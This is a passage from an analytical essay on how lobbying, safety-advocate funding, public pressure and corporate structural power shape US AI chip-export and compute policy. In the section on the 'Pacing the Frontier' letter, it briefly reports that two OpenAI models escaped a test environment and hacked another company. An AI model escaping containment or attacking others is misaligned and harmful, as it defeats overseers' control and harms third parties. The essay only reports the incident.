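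Having more support from committee chairs, subcommittee chairs or senior department officials did seem to help a side, though the correlations with success were modest (0.10 to 0.18). Support from party leaders or the White House showed no such pattern, often because both sides had it. It may therefore be more useful to ask what lobbyists do for a friendly committee chair than how much they spend.

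### Lobbying as help for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists bought votes or changed minds, they should concentrate on undecided legislators. The sums also look too small for bribery. One careful study found that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their donations by only about $180.

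They argue that lobbyists give free help to legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about many issues but have few staff and little time. A lobbyist works on only a few issues and can supply analysis, a draft amendment, a speech or a count of likely votes. This help doesn't change legislators' opinions, but it lets them do more to act on those opinions.

Suppose a senator's office has 100 staff hours a month for legislation and spends 10 of them on chip exports. A lobbyist writes a speech on chip exports that would have taken the staff five hours. If the office keeps dividing its time in the same proportions, it spends only half an hour of the time saved on chip exports and the rest on other issues, such as health care or crop prices. An office that spends 50 of its 100 hours on chip exports would spend two and a half of the five hours on them. The same work by the lobbyist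 therefore adds more effort on chip exports in the second office, so lobbyists give the most help to their strongest allies.

Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, where the donor adds money only if the recipient also contributes. A lobbyist can suggest an amendment and help promote it, but a senator's staff must also work on it. If the lobbyist's help doubles what staff achieve per hour, the amendment becomes a better use of their time than the office's other projects and may draw them away from those projects. Help also achieves more when it goes to a committee chair, who can advance or kill a bill with little effort. This fits the later finding by Baumgartner and colleagues about mid-level allies.

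The theory is encouraging for safety advocates because it predicts that legislators will make time for like-minded groups that have no voters or campaign money to offer. A senator who already distrusts China and has one junior aide for all of technology policy would benefit from the help of an engineer who knows how chip tracking works. The same engineer would achieve little with a senator who had no interest in the subject. Hall and Deardorff's lobbyists help legislators who already know what they want, unlike Haas's experts, who influence officials who have yet to decide. If Hall and Deardorff are right, safety advocates need allies before they can have influence, and on exports most of those allies are China hawks.

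### What safety advocates have built

The main funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes largely from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many of the movement's members fear a catastrophe from advanced AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described Open Philanthropy's grants to the research institutes that officials ask for advice. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. The RAND Corporation received $5.5 million for work on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023. According to its chief executive, RAND contributed analysis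 to President Biden's AI order later that year.

The network also supplies people. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays specialists in AI and other technologies to work in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows non-profits to do this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Another Moskovitz and Tuna organisation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

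Some fellows have worked on chip policy. According to Horizon's profiles, one supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at BIS. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office around the time he introduced his 2025 bill. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. The placement looks like a clear example of the help that Hall and Deardorff describe, since it gave free expert labour to a senator who was already a China hawk. But without a draft or an email showing what the fellow did, it is not evidence that the fellow influenced the bill.

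A third part of the network lobbies openly. Encode, which began as a student campaign, and the Alliance for Secure AI both press for rules on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on lobbying between July and September 2024, and both of its in-house lobbyists had worked for the Senate. One of the bills it lobbied on funds the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. Nvidia's lobbying averaged only $160,000 a quarter that year, so a young non-profit was apparently outspending the world's leading AI chip designer, although the comparison is rough because the two used different accounting methods. Nvidia overtook it in 2025 by increasing its lobbying almost eightfold, much as Olson would expect from a company that had begun to fear for a large market.

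The next table shows federal lobbying spending on all subjects, in millions of dollars. The figures come mostly from Issue One, including its analysis of the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's 2025 figure is the sum of the amounts in Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | almost 6 |
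| Alphabet | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | about 2.3 (January to September) | 1.97 |

The difference in staff is at least as large. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta for 86. Across all organisations, more than 3,500 people reported lobbying on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Many of them worked on copyright, child safety or government contracts and may never have discussed chips.

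There is money on both sides of the debate over chip exports, so on that issue at least, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic, which wants tight controls on chips to China, reported $2.11 million in lobbying spending for July to September 2026, almost as much as Nvidia's $2.15 million, according to Infobae. Anthropic's lobbyists had worked on the Banks bill the year before. Election money is also divided, though unevenly. By early 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that backs AI safety rules, while an industry-funded super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had raised more than $125 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*.

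Lobbying reports also leave out most of what the advocates have built. CSET's two grants total $97 million, more than the $71 million that Issue One says eight of the largest technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The grants were for several years of research on many subjects, not for lobbying. But Hall and Deardorff say legislators need research and staff time most, and safety advocates trail companies by much less in these than in the table. Companies also have advantages that lobbying reports leave out, such as the friendship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump.

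### The dispute over the network

Critics say that a few donors have bought an unrepresentative group a large role in AI policy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that this influence was hidden. He and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

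Critics also worried about who would profit. The network's experts favoured licences for developers of advanced AI, which Raji thought would protect the companies already in the lead. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of these companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in which their funders had a stake.

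The funder and Horizon rejected most of this. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the OpenAI grant was for safety research and gave the funder no shares. He also said many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Congressional offices that hosted fellows said their own members and senior staff made the decisions. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

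The claim about screening is harder to accept in full. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular view. A programme can also favour one outlook without testing applicants' beliefs, because people who worry about AI are more likely to hear of it and apply.

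Levine's answer on profit was that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers. This defends a compute threshold well but licensing less well, because a newcomer that wants to compete with the leaders would need permission first. Anthropic could gain commercially from export controls even if everyone involved is sincere.

The charge that the network is unrepresentative is largely true, but Olson's theory suggests that the alternative might have been no network at all. Almost everyone would benefit from avoiding an AI disaster whether or not they paid for the work, so hardly anyone has a reason to pay. Zwetsloot said that Congress should have its own technical staff to keep corporate lobbying from overpowering it, and that he hoped fellowships would become unnecessary. Such staff would address much of the criticism but would also reduce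 the advocates' access. Fuller disclosure of who pays each fellow would take little effort, and David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for it.

Critics and supporters may both overrate what the network can do. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the people he emailed to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because it was not yet final. Few campaigns get a draft into that many offices. Two senators proposed a licensing plan the same year, but Congress has not passed one.

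Some congressional offices presumably want a fellow and do not get one. Comparing them with offices that did get one would be a better way to judge the fellows' influence than listing placements. If fellows change minds, the offices that got one should become more favourable to chip controls than the others, whatever their members thought before. If Hall and Deardorff are right, fellows should make a difference almost entirely in offices that already favoured controls, by helping them produce more letters, amendments and bills.

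## The view that public and worker numbers decide

A fellow or lobbyist can do a lot for a legislator who already wants chip controls but has little influence on one who doesn't care. Campaign groups try to make more legislators care by showing them that voters care about the issue. They think safety advocates who rely on memos and private meetings are competing with companies at what companies do best.

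PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in 2023, organises protests and wants an international halt to training the most powerful models. ControlAI briefs legislators on the risk of human extinction from AI and helps members of the public write to them. The Future of Life Institute is best known for open letters. In March 2023, it used one to ask AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it.

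Supporters of this approach argue that a company can offer a legislator technical help, investment in the district and money for the next election, which a safety group can seldom match, but that legislators also need votes. Safety groups could have the advantage there, because almost everyone would suffer from an AI disaster and few people work for a chipmaker. A legislator can also agree with an adviser in private and then do nothing without consequence, whereas a few hundred letters from constituents make doing nothing riskier. Policies won without public pressure are also easy to undo. President Biden's reporting threshold had no popular movement behind it, and his successor revoked it within a month of taking office.

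The 2023 letter is a problem for the campaigners' view, because no leading developer paused. The campaigners can reply that the letter put the danger in the news, and that signatures work only if people follow them with calls, protests and votes.

### Why business wins when few people are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed the theory that best supports the campaigners. He studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers but most voters ignore. His main finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue.

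When an issue gets little public attention, companies win through what Culpepper calls quiet politics. According to his *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), managers owe their influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not campaign donations. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he describes how this deference works. Governments pass technical questions to expert committees, and companies appoint many of the members. Journalists also depend on businesspeople to explain the subject and supply a good quote.

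Weaker groups can win if they get the media to cover an issue and the public to worry about it. Politicians then expect voters to notice what they decide, and the companies' advantage shrinks. A study by Mark Smith, which American Affairs summarises, fits this account. Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a very large lobby, took a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side.

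In a quiet dispute, the advantage goes to whoever officials regard as the expert, which may be a safety researcher while the problem is new and a chipmaker's engineers later on. Culpepper and Haas can therefore both be right, although they seem to disagree because Haas expects experts to do best before an issue becomes political.

Culpepper discusses several limits on public attention. People can follow only a few issues at a time, so most economic rules will always get little notice. Even on a prominent issue, voters are likely to care whether a rule exists but not about its details. For example, the public could force Congress to require chip tracking, but companies could still get a longer deadline in committee.

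Companies have also learned to campaign in public. Swiss business associations defeated a popular proposal for an inheritance tax by arguing that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms, though Swiss business lost votes on immigration and executive pay. Companies do worse when they are divided, because a government can then play them off against each other, as the British government did with large banks after the financial crisis. AI companies are divided over chip exports, which should help anyone who wants tighter controls.

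Public anger may also hurt only the companies that a government can do without. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks but kept its deals with German carmakers, whose factories the economy relied on. A company about to build several large data centres is probably more like the carmakers.

Culpepper worries most that salience depends on a shared source of news. If people who follow different outlets hear about entirely different events, politicians have less reason to fear that voters will notice a favour to business. Populist distrust of experts both helps and hurts safety advocates, because it weakens the companies' claim to expertise as well as the advocates' own.

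### Whether policy follows public opinion

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gave a much bleaker account of voters' influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded which interest groups were for or against the change. Then they checked whether it happened within four years.

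The table shows how strongly each group's support predicted a change, first on its own and then with the other two groups taken into account. A higher number means a stronger link. The figures are from Bashir (2015), who reprinted them in a critique of the study.

| Group | On its own | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th income percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens (90th income percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
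| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On this evidence, average citizens got what they wanted only when richer people or organised groups wanted it too. That is a serious problem for both the campaigners and Culpepper. Pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, so public attention should have helped average citizens on these questions.

Other researchers have criticized the result on several grounds. Average and affluent citizens gave such similar answers (a correlation of 0.94) that it is hard to separate their effects. Bashir simulated data with the same properties. When he set the true influence of average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method's estimate was close to zero in over 20% of trials. Gilens and Page published a response to the simulation.

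A simpler check is to count who won when average citizens and the rich disagreed. Bashir found 185 such cases, and average citizens got their way in 47% of them. In *When do the rich win*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien similarly found that the rich won 53% of disagreements. They also found that the two groups agreed more than 90% of the time.

The newest criticism is by Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. It concerns Gilens's related work, which looked only at policies where support in two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. This sounds sensible but can hide influence. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave an example with invented numbers, in which politicians give both groups equal weight:

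| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, adoption becomes more likely as support among the poor rises. But if a researcher looks only at B and C, where the groups disagree, support among the poor rises from 30% to 70% while the chance of adoption stays at 50%. The poor then appear to have no influence, even though politicians give their views the same weight as those of the rich.

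Enns also objects to treating the 90th percentile as an economic elite. In 2022, that percentile meant a family income of just over $155,000, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The data therefore can't show how much influence billionaires have. When Enns analysed the public as a whole, policy reflected what people wanted, even after he accounted for the positions of business and mass-membership groups.

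Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, asked Enns whether this changed the conclusion much. At a given level of support, a policy is still more likely to pass if the affluent like it more than the poor do. Enns replied that this pattern needs an explanation but does not show that politicians ignore everyone else. That seems right. The critics have seriously weakened the claim that ordinary people have almost no influence, but they have done much less to weaken the claim that richer people have more.

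The simplest numbers in this dispute may be the most useful to safety advocates. Bashir reports that changes happened 23% of the time when neither average nor affluent citizens favoured them, and 47% of the time when at least 80% of average citizens did. Such broad support went with about double the chance of success, but changes that had it still failed more often than not.

### Agreeing, acting and being hard to replace

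These studies measure how many people agree with a statement in a poll. Agreeing commits respondents to nothing, and a legislator may doubt that it will affect anyone's vote, since a person can support limits on AI and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

A smaller group of people call an office, attend a hearing, protest, or vote against someone because of one decision, and their effort shows a legislator that they care. The survey data give some reason to think that organisation makes a difference. Bashir notes that Gilens's own 2012 book gives mass-membership groups much of the credit for social welfare policy following the wishes of low- and middle-income citizens more closely than other policy does. But the form of action matters, since mass-comment campaigns to US agencies have had little measurable effect on final rules.

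Workers with scarce skills can have influence in much smaller numbers, because they can withhold something their employer needs. Belfield describes two campaigns against autonomous weapons. An open letter in 2015 eventually gathered signatures from 4,500 AI and robotics researchers. By 2020 governments were discussing the weapons but had not agreed on a ban. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would stop working with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing such weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on them. The 50 researchers' request was much easier to grant than a ban, but they could also withhold their collaboration.

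Most successes of this kind have been against employers or research partners. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Employees can also affect public policy indirectly. Belfield cites research finding that pressure from highly educated workforces was a large part of why US companies publicly supported gay rights. If AI researchers can influence their companies in the same way, and those companies can influence the government, a few hundred researchers could have more effect on policy than several million poll respondents.

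### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist.

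Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it appeared. The total soon passed 1,200. The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped to organise the letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the idea. In a statement to CNN, OpenAI agreed that developers might need to pace AI and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

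The letter is a weaker test of worker power than its number of signatories suggests. It contains no threat to resign or stop work. The signatories also included company leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so it is hard to say that the staff were putting pressure on management.

The timing doesn't show who persuaded whom either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview on the day the letter appeared that the world might have to pace AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. That incident could have influenced both the staff and the executives. Google and Meta would be a better test, because many of their employees signed and neither company had endorsed the letter. If either company later supported pacing, and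 internal messages showed that managers feared losing researchers over the issue, that would be good evidence of worker power.

The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder quotes several of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted AI developers to start designing the tools before the government got involved. A request to prepare for a possible slowdown could attract all three, whereas a specific limit on training compute would probably have lost some of them. The broader request also leaves officials free to do very little and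 claim they have complied.

The US government has since tightened some controls on compute, but for a different purpose. The remote-access rule of November 2026 targets Chinese companies and does not let officials slow American developers, and there is no public evidence that the letter influenced it. The rule could still help with what the letter asked for. Countries that agreed to limit AI training would need to find large clusters of chips and learn who was using them. Records of cloud customers and the location checks in the Chip Security Act would each provide part of that information.

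Outside government, the letter did lead to work on verification. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed the letter's claims and then published detailed proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. One group of proposals would speed up the development of technology for checking that parties to an AI agreement are keeping to it, even if they distrust each other. If pacing became necessary, Fist, Khan and colleagues would first define when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies past that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would presumably change what companies use their chips for without capping how many they have.

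Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms. They argue for preparing now partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. This might encourage campaigners, because it suggests that angry voters can make officials more willing to listen to moderate experts, even experts who think the voters are wrong.

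### What should happen if numbers decide

If this view is right, compute policy should change after public attention rises or after an election, and move towards what voters want, while companies keep winning the disputes that few people follow. The 2026 midterm elections and the protests against data centres are good opportunities to test this. Researchers would need to measure attention before they know the outcome, for instance by counting news stories about a bill while it is still in committee. Otherwise they could explain any defeat for business by saying that the public must have cared.

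What people focus on also matters. Voters worried about electricity prices may stop a data centre without having any opinion on chip exports. General attention to AI should therefore help a chip export bill less than attention to the bill itself, and it should help least with the bill's technical details.

If this view is right, broad support without organised action should change little. To test this, a researcher could compare two AI measures that are about equally popular in polls, only one of which has a campaign that brings crowds to hearings and can turn voters against a legislator. If both measures do equally well, the campaign added nothing. Strict rules adopted with hardly any public attention would also count against the view. The remote-access rule may be an example, since few voters could have heard of it before it took effect.

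## The view that companies and states decide

The remote-access rule gave China hawks what they wanted and placed no limit on American developers. People who think companies and states decide would expect both results. They think safety advocates win only when a powerful company or government already wants the same rule, and that the final text then keeps whatever serves that ally and drops the parts that would have made AI safer.

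The fate of two of President Biden's policies fits this pattern. Hawks supported his chip export licences, and President Trump kept the licensing system, though he later allowed many more chips to be exported under it. The reporting duty for very large training runs had no equally powerful supporters, and Trump revoked it. The comparison is imperfect because the reporting duty was part of a broad executive order that Trump had promised to repeal.

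### Why governments do what companies need

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). A government in a market economy depends on private companies for jobs, goods and growth, but it cannot order them to invest, so it has to give them reasons to. If officials fail to do this, they risk a recession and losing the next election, so they consider what business needs even without being lobbied.

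In a later essay, *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom argued that reforms that hurt business are punished even if nobody plans or wants it. Companies facing a costly new rule invest less, some of their workers lose their jobs, and voters blame the government.

AI developers and cloud companies have a good deal of this power. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were spending a combined $320 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). A president who wanted to cap training compute would have to consider the effect on that investment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that OpenAI has threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government does not support it enough. But Lindblom's argument holds even without threats, because officials can anticipate what a company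 might do.

Structural power should protect companies better from some compute rules than from others. A ban on chip sales to China costs Nvidia money but doesn't close any American data centres, whereas a limit on training in the United States could stop new ones from being built. If Lindblom is right, safety advocates should find domestic limits much harder to win than export controls, even if they put the same research and staff behind both.

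Lindblom's critics, notably David Vogel, pointed out that American companies lost many fights over pollution and consumer safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s, even though the economy depended on business then too. Structural power changes slowly, so it can't easily explain why a company wins one year and loses the next. It also explains little about what happens when the government has an urgent goal of its own, such as keeping chips from a military rival.

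### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups with different motives can support the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. They had money to reward politicians privately for supporting the ban, which the politicians could defend in public with the Baptists' moral argument.

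The theory also helps explain what form a rule takes. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes an example. Environmentalists wanted less sulphur pollution from power plants, and coal producers in the eastern United States wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let power companies switch to cleaner western coal. Instead, the government made new plants install expensive equipment to remove sulphur, whichever coal they burned. Ackerman and Hassler argued that this cost billions of dollars more than necessary and could even make the air dirtier in some places, because companies would keep old plants running longer.

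A compute rule could go wrong in the same way. Safety advocates might want a system for checking any very large training run, in any country, while hawks want one that finds chips in China. A law that tracked only exports would fully satisfy the hawks, but it would give the advocates some useful technology and no check on the American companies that train most of the leading models.

The Baptists matter in Yandle's theory because bootleggers can hardly campaign for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales in their own name. Similarly, a developer that wants a safety rule because it would burden competitors needs safety advocates to make the public case. Hawks can make their own case because national security is already a respectable argument. Advocates may therefore be easier to replace in an alliance with hawks than in one with companies.

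### Two accusations of capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has shaped policy to serve its own interests. Critics on both sides accuse AI companies of it, but they disagree about which policies the companies have captured.

AI Now argues that talk of an AI "arms race" with China links national security with the profits of leading AI companies. In the 2010s and early 2020s, companies used the race mainly to argue against new laws, including a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust bills. Since about 2023, AI Now says, the same argument has also supported subsidies, public investment and export controls. President Biden attached conditions to this help, and President Trump removed many of them. The companies got support and light rules at home, and anyone who asked for accountability seemed to be helping China.

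*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), gives this some support. They catalogued 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found that appeals to the national interest were among the arguments that most often accompanied them. The catalogue shows how common the argument is, but not whether it changed any decision.

Export controls are the weakest part of AI Now's case. AI Now concedes that the controls have closed a huge market to American hardware companies and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". Phenomenal World describes an alliance between security officials and technology companies that lasted only while both gained from it. In March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to the best American chips. By that summer, Nvidia's chief executive had personally persuaded the president to let sales of one chip model to China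 resume. AI developers may benefit from the whole package, but chipmakers want only part of it.

David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, made nearly the opposite accusation. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought hurt start-ups. He repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving the White House. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes his argument that frightened officials would pass strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and that smaller companies and open models would disappear as a result. Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices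 that license American drivers and are known for their queues.

A version of this argument applies to compute thresholds. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that frontier AI advances quickly, so a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will later cover smaller ones that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the leading companies as companies than set a threshold for each model. Ball later became the main author of the Trump administration's AI plan.

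Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that many of the rules he supports exempt small companies. SB 53, a California law that makes developers publish their safety protocols, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. The exemption largely answers the charge about start-ups. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large companies, because a developer that already publishes its protocols has less to change than one that does not.

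Both sides have interests that make their accusations convenient. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks could fairly accuse anyone of capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry. It also asked whether Anthropic could fairly talk of fear while raising billions to advance AI. Answering these questions would not settle who is right about a particular rule.

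### What 17 interviews found

Better evidence on capture comes from people who watch policy being made. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and funders. Nobody they approached worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a good policy that a company wanted does not count. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

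| Channel | Interviews naming it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which risks and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, or supply computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their systems, or release only flattering ones |
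| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence news coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money, speaking invitations or prestige |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more than they can read |

The other channels, including the hiring of former officials, each came up in six interviews or fewer. The counts reflect what these experts thought was important, not how well each channel works, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Still, agenda-setting ranked first and donations ranked much lower, which fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that money does not predict well who wins.

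Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. One European interviewee said companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by raising its compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant because the billion-dollar cost of a training run already kept newcomers out. The other said AI developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business and so had little to protect.

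The second reason is out of date. Kahn cites reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. The first reason is still strong for the most expensive models but weaker for companies that build on open models or train cheaper ones. So the interviews are much stronger evidence against Sacks's claim as a description of 2024 than of 2026.

A former congressional staffer warned Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, because they have more data than anyone else and can produce figures that outsiders cannot check. On the expert view, these same details are where safety researchers would have the most influence. The staffer also thought that extra technical staff in Congress made the most extreme regulation less likely. If so, fellowship programmes may help pass moderate rules while making strict ones harder to pass.

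### How safety research can help companies avoid rules

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to resist regulation. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel. A company that already has a safety policy can tell legislators that a law would add little.

Their best example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Leading developers have promised to add safeguards if tests show a model has reached a certain level of danger. The companies describe these tests as rigorous, which makes the voluntary promise look sufficient, but they also say the science of testing is young, which makes a law look premature. In 2024, Amodei wrote about SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively,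 too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government the year before.

Open models are another example. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final law exempts much of it. Yew and Judge also worry that when AI systems supervise other AI systems, it may be unclear who is legally responsible if something goes wrong.

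They do not claim that the techniques fail, and they do not try to measure how much these arguments moved legislators. The argument that the science is young can also be correct, since a law that required a particular test in 2024 might have locked in a bad one. Anthropic did not simply oppose SB 1047 either. Amodei told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The AI Now Institute notes that much of the industry fought the bill hard, even though it covered only a narrow class of models.

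A compute threshold partly avoids this problem, because a regulator can count training operations without waiting for better tests. But the duties it triggers often depend on tests, as they did in Biden's order. Safety advocates could therefore win a threshold while companies largely decide what it requires.

### Anthropic's mixed interests

Anthropic is the hardest case to classify because it gains from many of the rules it says are necessary for safety.

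Amodei says the greatest threat to American leadership would be filling Chinese data centres with American chips that China cannot make itself. He says two Republican hawks, Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, agree. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 he rejected a ban on open models and called instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, rules for all sufficiently capable models, and action against large-scale distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. He denied ever wanting to protect AI companies from competition.

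Sceptics note that all three measures could help Anthropic. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals and may leave more chips for American buyers. Limits on distillation would stop competitors from copying its models cheaply, which Anthropic had accused Alibaba of doing. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, complained that the company lobbied for controls on Nvidia chips that its competitors rely on. The complaint is fair about Chinese competitors but not American ones, which can still buy the chips and would share any benefit.

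Anthropic's lobbying is weak evidence of its motives because it costs the company so little. At the rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $8.4 million a year on lobbying, roughly 0.01% of its revenue. A company could easily justify spending that much whether it cared only about profit or only about safety.

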